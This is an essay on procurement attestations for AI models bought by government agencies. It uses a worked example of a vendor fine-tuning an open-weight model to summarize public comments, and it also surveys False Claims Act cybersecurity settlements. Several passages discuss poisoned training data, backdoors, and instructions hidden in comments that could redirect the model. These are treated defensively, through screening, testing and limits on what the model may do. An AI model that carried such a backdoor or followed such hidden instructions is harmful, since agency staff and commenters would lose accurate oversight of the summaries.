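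A third party could test the model and vouch for the results. This suits open-weight models particularly well, because the tester doesn't need the developer's permission and one report can serve every agency that uses the same files. Agencies could share the cost. But a tester can attest only to its own tests, and it can't reconstruct the training data from the weights.

The remaining option is to declare the gap, which is always possible and always honest. The Common Form's procedure for closing gaps doesn't help here, because no plan will give a vendor records that another company kept or never made. The addendum therefore needs a separate place for facts that the signer can't obtain. For a fine-tuned model, the statement might read:

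> "On 5 October 2026, Example Apps downloaded Open-1 from the developer's account on Hugging Face. Annex K lists the files and their hashes, which match those on the developer's website. The weights are in safetensors format. From 12 to 23 October, Example Apps fine-tuned the model on the data in annex L, and by 6 November it had run the tests in annex M on the fine-tuned model. On 7 October, it asked the developer what data it had used to train Open-1 and how it had screened that data for poisoning, but the developer did not reply. Example Apps knows of no signed statement on either subject and makes no statement of its own on them."

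This is probably the best default for open-weight models today, with a developer's statement or an outside test report attached where one exists. The main risk is that every vendor will paste in the same last two sentences and officials will stop reading them. Requiring the vendor to ask the developer and report the date and the answer makes that a little less likely.

A declared gap should also affect what the agency lets the product do. An agency might reasonably use Open-1 to summarize public comments, with staff checking a sample. It should be much more cautious about letting the same model run commands on its network, where a backdoor could do far more damage. For that job, the agency could require a model whose developer will attest to the training data, or limit the agent to actions that would do little harm if an attacker were directing it.

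## Drafting, signing and checking the attestation

Example Apps, the vendor that downloaded Open-1 and got no reply from its developer, can still write an attestation worth having. Suppose it fine-tuned the model to summarize public comments on an agency's proposed rules. It sells the result as Summary-1 and delivers the files, which the agency runs on its own cloud servers. The attestation fits on one page because the details are in annexes:

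> To the best of my knowledge, on 4 December 2026:
>
> 1. This attestation covers only version 1.0 of Summary-1, which consists of the 12 files, including the system prompt, listed with their SHA-256 hashes in annex 1.
> 2. Example Apps made Summary-1 by fine-tuning Open-1, which it downloaded on 5 October 2026, and the hashes of the downloaded files matched those on the developer's website.
> 3. After screening, the fine-tuning data consisted of the 20,000 examples in annex 2: 17,600 past comments with staff summaries, which the agency supplied, and 2,400 examples that employees of Example Apps wrote.
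> 4. Example Apps first tried the screening on a copy of the data in which two employees had hidden 200 poisoned examples. The screening removed 148 of the poisoned examples and 2% of the rest.
> 5. On 1 December, five employees could copy or change the weights. The logs showed a second employee's approval for 30 of the 31 times anyone had done so, and annex 4 explains the exception.
> 6. By 6 November, version 1.0 had summarized 2,000 comments that Example Apps kept out of training, and reviewers found a serious error, as annex 5 defines it, in 61 of the summaries.
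> 7. Example Apps does not know what data the developer used to train Open-1 or how it screened that data, and the developer has not answered its request of 7 October.
> 8. Example Apps has not tested whether instructions hidden in a comment can change the summary. Its head of testing will do so by 29 January 2027 and send the agency the results.
> 9. Example Apps will tell the contracting officer within seven days if it learns that any of these statements was wrong or that it has stopped requiring a second approval. It will sign a new attestation before it delivers different files.
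> 10. I have read the annexes, and I rely on signed statements from the three employees in annex 7, who led the work on data, security and testing.

Each sentence needs something behind it that a reviewer could ask to see:

| Sentence | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and version | Artifact | The files, whose hashes the agency can recompute |
| 2. Base model | Artifact | Download log, and a dated copy of the developer's list of hashes |
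| 3. Data | Artifact | Manifest with hashes, and the agency's own record of what it sent |
| 4. Poisoning defenses | Practice | The 200 test examples, and logs of the trial and the real screening |
| 5. Weights | Practice | Access list and approval log |
| 6. Evaluation | Practice | The comments, the summaries and the reviewers' scores |
| 7. Gap: base model's data | Practice | The message to the developer |
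| 8. Gap: hidden instructions | Practice, with a promise | Test plan with a named person and a date |
| 9. Duty to update | Promise | A matching term in the contract |
| 10. Basis for signing | Practice | The three employees' statements |

The data in sentence 3 could have been poisoned before the agency passed it on. Members of the public wrote the comments, and anyone who guessed that the agency would train a model on them could have submitted poisoned ones years ago. The agency should sign a similar statement about how it chose and stored the comments.

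Sentence 7 includes no plan because only the developer could close that gap. Example Apps could have run the test in sentence 8 before delivery. If the product did anything riskier than write summaries for staff to read, an agency might reasonably refuse to wait for the test.

### Two sentences that Example Apps struck out

An early draft said:

> "Summary-1 represents all commenters' views fairly."

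This is what the agency most wants to know, but it is a behavior claim, and the company and the agency may disagree about what is fair. The 61 serious errors already suggest that it is false for some commenters. Example Apps could instead report separate error rates for comments that support a proposed rule and comments that oppose it. A large difference would be more useful to the agency than the officer's opinion.

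The other sentence said:

> "Example Apps protects its model weights with industry-leading security."

This sentence fails the test for an attestable sentence because nothing a reviewer could find would prove it false. Sentence 5, which replaced it, is less impressive and reveals one missing approval.

### Who can know enough to sign

The officer who signs may have watched most of the work in a small company, but in a large one, probably nobody with the authority to sign knows both how the data team screened a corpus and who can open the weight files. The people who did the work therefore usually sign internal statements first, as in sentence 10, and the officer relies on those.

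Past fraud cases suggest that companies should take these internal statements seriously. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the head of security at the defense contractor MORSECORP sued the company, alleging that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. Whistleblowers can receive a share of any settlement, so their accounts aren't neutral. Still, if the head of security won't sign the supporting statement, the officer gets a useful warning before signing the attestation instead of learning of the problem in a lawsuit.

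The signer also chooses the scope. The Common Form has boxes for a company-wide attestation, a single product, or several products and versions. A company-wide attestation makes some sense for practices such as multi-factor authentication, but it can't cover the training data of one model. Example Apps should therefore tick the box for an individual product and fill in the version number.

If the supplier attaches an approved assessor's report instead of signing, CISA requires the assessor to cover every element of the form. It doesn't require the assessor to cover an agency's addendum, so the agency should still ask for a signature on the ten sentences or extend the assessor's task to include them.

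### What "to the best of my knowledge" does

The phrase turns a statement about the company into a statement about what the officer knows. If an engineer secretly kept a sixth person's access open, sentence 5 is wrong, but the officer has not lied. Few officers would sign without this protection, and it's unreasonable to expect them to.

The buyer can't tell from the phrase alone how much the officer knows, because an officer who made no inquiries can use it as readily as one who spent a week reading logs. Sentence 10 largely fixes this problem by stating what the officer read and whom they relied on. It also makes carelessness easier to prove, which matters for liability.

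### Which changes end the attestation

A dated statement about version 1.0 stays true forever. What changes is whether it describes the product the agency is using. The Common Form's automatic extension to later versions is reasonable for a list of practices but unsuitable for Summary-1, so the addendum should say which changes require a new signature:

| Change | What still describes the product | What Example Apps must do |
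|---|---|---|
| Any retraining, even on the same data | The base model and the gap in its records | Issue new hashes, repeat the evaluation and sign again |
| New fine-tuning data | The same | Also issue a new manifest and screen the new data |
| New base model | Almost nothing | Start again |
| New system prompt, same weights | Base model, data, poisoning defenses and control of the weights | Issue new hashes, repeat the evaluation and sign again |
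| Change in who can access the weights | Everything except the access count | Update sentence 5 at the next signature, or within seven days if second approvals stop |

An expiry date is also worth adding, perhaps a year after signature. Without one, an attestation could remain on file long after the people listed in annex 7 have left and nobody can explain the records.

### What a false statement can cost

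One of the two federal laws that matter most here is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases. The Common Form cites this law on its first page. The law applies even if the government paid nothing, but prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, so an honest mistake is not a crime.

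The False Claims Act is a civil law, and the bigger practical risk for most companies. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that is material to one. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Two of the law's requirements shape how an attestation should look:

- Knowledge. The law counts actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. It doesn't require intent to defraud. An officer who avoids asking the security team about access logs can therefore be liable despite not knowing what the logs show. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that what matters is what the defendant actually believed, so a company can't escape by having its lawyers invent a more convenient reading later.
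- Materiality. The false statement must have a natural tendency to influence payment, or be capable of doing so. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding". It added that if the government pays in full while knowing that a supplier broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

An agency that files attestations without reading them could therefore weaken its own case. The contract should require a valid attestation before the agency accepts or pays for Summary-1. The official should record which of the attestation's sentences affected the decision. If the agency later learns that one of them is false, it should object in writing and get legal advice before it pays the next invoice.

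### What companies have settled over

Since 2022, the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity. Hogan Lovells counts seven settlements in such cases in 2025, and National Law Review puts the money recovered that year at more than $50 million.

The closest precedent for a development attestation is the settlement with Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The company agreed to pay $9.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations Arising*. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, without an adequate program for finding and fixing the flaws, and falsely represented that the software adhered to standards, including NIST's. A model developer that loosely claims to follow NIST's AI profile would be making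 a similar statement.

Most other cases concern defense contractors' own networks. These contractors must implement NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information, SP 800-171, and report a score between -203 and 110. MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was -142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The company admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. *For Better or MORSE* (Kanu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this was the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its score. MORSECORP's eleven-month delay is a good argument for the seven-day limit in sentence 9.

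LOGZONE, a logistics contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at -170 in February 2024, and it agreed to pay $507,144, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny of* (2026). Half of that was restitution, and Alston & Bird describe a settlement of twice the restitution as typical. Beard (2025) reported in *Georgia Tech agrees to DOJ settlement over alleged failure of implementing defense* that Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over an allegedly falsified assessment.

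Several other settlements bear on particular sentences in the attestation:

- Scope. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over just one of Honeywell's networks, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). An officer who signs for a whole company is also signing for its worst-run system.
- Inherited problems. ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million over failures between 2018 and 2024, including storing sensitive data with a cloud provider without proper safeguards. As Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reported, the parent company said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and fixed it by October. A company that buys an AI developer should check old attestations before it lets them stand.
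- Suppliers further up the chain. Swiss Automation, which machines metal parts, sold to defense contractors rather than to the government. It still agreed to pay $421,234 over allegations that it had caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234 to Resolve Alleged False*. A base-model developer that gives a vendor a false statement to attach could conceivably face the same allegation. One that posts weights for free and makes no statement is much harder to reach.
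- Plans to close gaps. Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over contracts that ran from 2018 to 2025, according to Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*. One allegation was that the company had poorly documented its plans for fixing weaknesses and had not fully carried them out, according to a Japanese news summary, AiSeek's *ジョンソン・コントロールズ、連邦政府のサイバーセキュリティーを巡る疑惑の解決で500万ドル支払いに合意* (2026). If so, Example Apps should treat the January date in sentence 8 as a serious commitment.

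Admitting a problem early seems to help. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner received credit for reporting their own violations and settled for $1.75 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*.

These cases show that the government will pursue false security statements even when no breach has occurred. Much of the law remains untested, though, because companies usually settle without admitting liability and, as Hogan Lovells notes, the government rarely litigates. Most of the cases began with a whistleblower. In the ILC, Illumina, MORSECORP and Honeywell cases, the whistleblower received 18% or 19% of the settlement, which gives employees a strong incentive to report problems but doesn't help if nobody inside the company notices them. None of these settlements involved the Common Form or a trained model.

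### Why vague wording suits the signer

LOGZONE's perfect score was risky because anyone with access could check it against a fixed list of requirements. If the company had written only that it "takes reasonable steps to protect sensitive information", the government would have found it much harder to prove the statement false. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to replace "five employees" with "a limited number of authorized personnel". This makes the officer safer, but the buyer no longer knows whether the number is five or 500.

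The protection is incomplete. Under *SuperValu*, an officer who privately believes the company's steps are unreasonable may still be liable for saying otherwise. Under *Escobar*, the government can also sue over some half-truths, where a supplier makes specific statements about its product but omits that it broke an important requirement. Declaring gaps therefore protects the signer and informs the buyer.

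An agency can't promise suppliers immunity from either law, but it can reduce their incentive to be vague. It can state in the solicitation that it will not mark a supplier down merely for disclosing a gap or promptly correcting an error, and that it will treat any sentence without a number, date or named record as blank. Suppliers may not believe the promise about disclosures and corrections until they have seen an agency keep it.

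### How the receiving official checks it

The order of the checks matters, because some of them can make the rest unnecessary.

**1. Match the product.** The official, or someone on the technical staff, computes the hashes of the 12 delivered files and compares them with those in annex 1. For an online service, the official compares the version the service reports with the one in the attestation, and asks for a hardware attestation if the provider offers one. If the product doesn't match, the official should stop and ask for the right document.

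**2. Reading the gaps.** The official should read the rest of the attestation in light of the gaps in sentences 7 and 8. Nobody will vouch for the data behind Open-1, so the good screening record in sentence 4 covers only a small part of what the model learned. An official who reads the test results first may already have decided to approve the product before reaching the gaps.

**3. Grade the support for each claim.** Four grades are enough:

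| Grade | Support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The officer's bare word | "The developer has not answered", with no message attached |
| 1 | A document the company wrote | The reviewers' scores behind sentence 6 |
| 2 | A signed record that a system made at the time | A signed approval log behind sentence 5 |
| 3 | Inspection by the agency or another outsider | The hashes in sentence 1, once the agency has recomputed them |

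Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) use a similar scale from 0 to 3 in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework with ATLAS Aligned*. They rate the strength of a security control rather than the evidence for it. However, they accept only records that can be inspected, such as configuration files, build logs and scan reports, and ignore narrative statements.

Huang and colleagues' results are also a reason not to average the grades. They assessed five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if certain controls in each had the top score. In one project, the overall risk index fell from 324 to 266, but the worst remaining risk did not change because it depended on controls that were still missing. In the same way, a grade of 3 for the hashes does not strengthen a poisoning claim graded 0. The official should ask for better support where a false claim would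 do the most harm.

**4. The official asks for two or three records at random.** The official might pick one of the 31 uses of the weight files, one of the 2,000 scored summaries and one of the 20,000 training examples, and ask for the records behind them. It is important that the official chooses them, and only after the officer has signed.

Three random requests have only a 27% chance of finding a bad record if one in ten is missing or wrong, and an 88% chance if half are. The check therefore mainly catches companies that never kept proper records. The way a company responds is also informative. Example Apps should be able to find an existing log entry quickly, and a document dated last week that describes October's work is a reason to ask questions.

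**5. Staff should run the agency's own tests.** According to sentence 6, about 3% of summaries contain serious errors. If staff check 100 summaries of similar comments using the definition in annex 5, they should find about three with serious errors. Nine or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the official would have good reason to suspect that the company's reviewers missed errors or that the agency's comments are harder to summarize. Staff should also plant instructions in a few comments to see whether the model follows them, rather than wait until January for the company's results.

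Private buyers can do this too if they negotiate for it. Zava recommends using the structure of GSA's clause in ordinary commercial renewals, without assuming that a private company has GSA's bargaining power.

**6. Decide on conditions.** Under the rules behind the Common Form, an agency could use software with declared gaps if it found the supplier's documentation "satisfactory", according to *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*. The same approach works for the addendum, though the agency has to decide for itself what counts as satisfactory.

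A sensible decision would be to approve Summary-1 only for drafting summaries, give it no access to other systems, and have staff compare a sample of its summaries with the original comments each week. The approval would lapse on 29 January unless the test results arrive. If Example Apps wanted the same model to decide which comments staff read, the official should probably refuse for now, because a hidden instruction could then prevent staff from seeing a comment.

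### Signs of a poor attestation

Some problems are visible before any checking:

- It names a product but no version, or says "and successor models".
- It declares no gaps, or gives a perfect score with no outside inspection, as LOGZONE did.
- It gives percentages without the counts behind them.
- Its verbs describe intentions, such as "aims to" or "is committed to".
- The plan for closing a gap has no date or responsible person, or repeats last year's plan with a new date.
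- The signer can't say who did the work.
- Whole paragraphs match another supplier's attestation, including the facts that ought to differ.

None of these proves that a statement is false. A small company may have copied a bad template, and a phone call will often settle the question. But several of them together suggest that nobody examined the records before signing.

### Whether attestations change what suppliers do

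There is little direct evidence on whether the attestation requirement changed suppliers' practices. Vought gave none when he called the Common Form's procedures unproven. The form can't settle the question because it covers a supplier's current practices but not its earlier ones. A proper study would compare suppliers' practices before and after the requirement, or compare suppliers that had to sign with similar ones that didn't.

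The mandate also had little time to work. Agencies had to start collecting forms for critical software within three months of the form's approval and for other software within six, as the National Law Review reported in *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*. Most suppliers therefore faced the requirement for about sixteen months, from September 2024 to January 2026. It also never became a standard contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already withdrawn a directive to write the collection process into the federal procurement rules, and that many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form. Suppliers that expected the form to disappear had less reason to change anything for it.

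Defense contracting offers indirect evidence, most of it discouraging. Contractors had to implement SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, yet MORSECORP's self-reported score was 246 points too high and LOGZONE's was 280 points too high. These are cases the government caught, so they don't show how common such errors are. But in July 2026, more than eight years after that deadline, the Pentagon halted the next phase of its contractor certification program, probably in part because companies were still struggling to meet the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*.

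Requirements that a machine can enforce look more promising, as the contrast between Maven Central's mandatory signatures and Hugging Face's optional ones suggests. If an agency's servers refuse any file not listed in annex 1, the agency can be fairly sure that Example Apps will keep its hashes correct. It has much less reason to assume that the company will keep asking for a second approval when nobody is checking.
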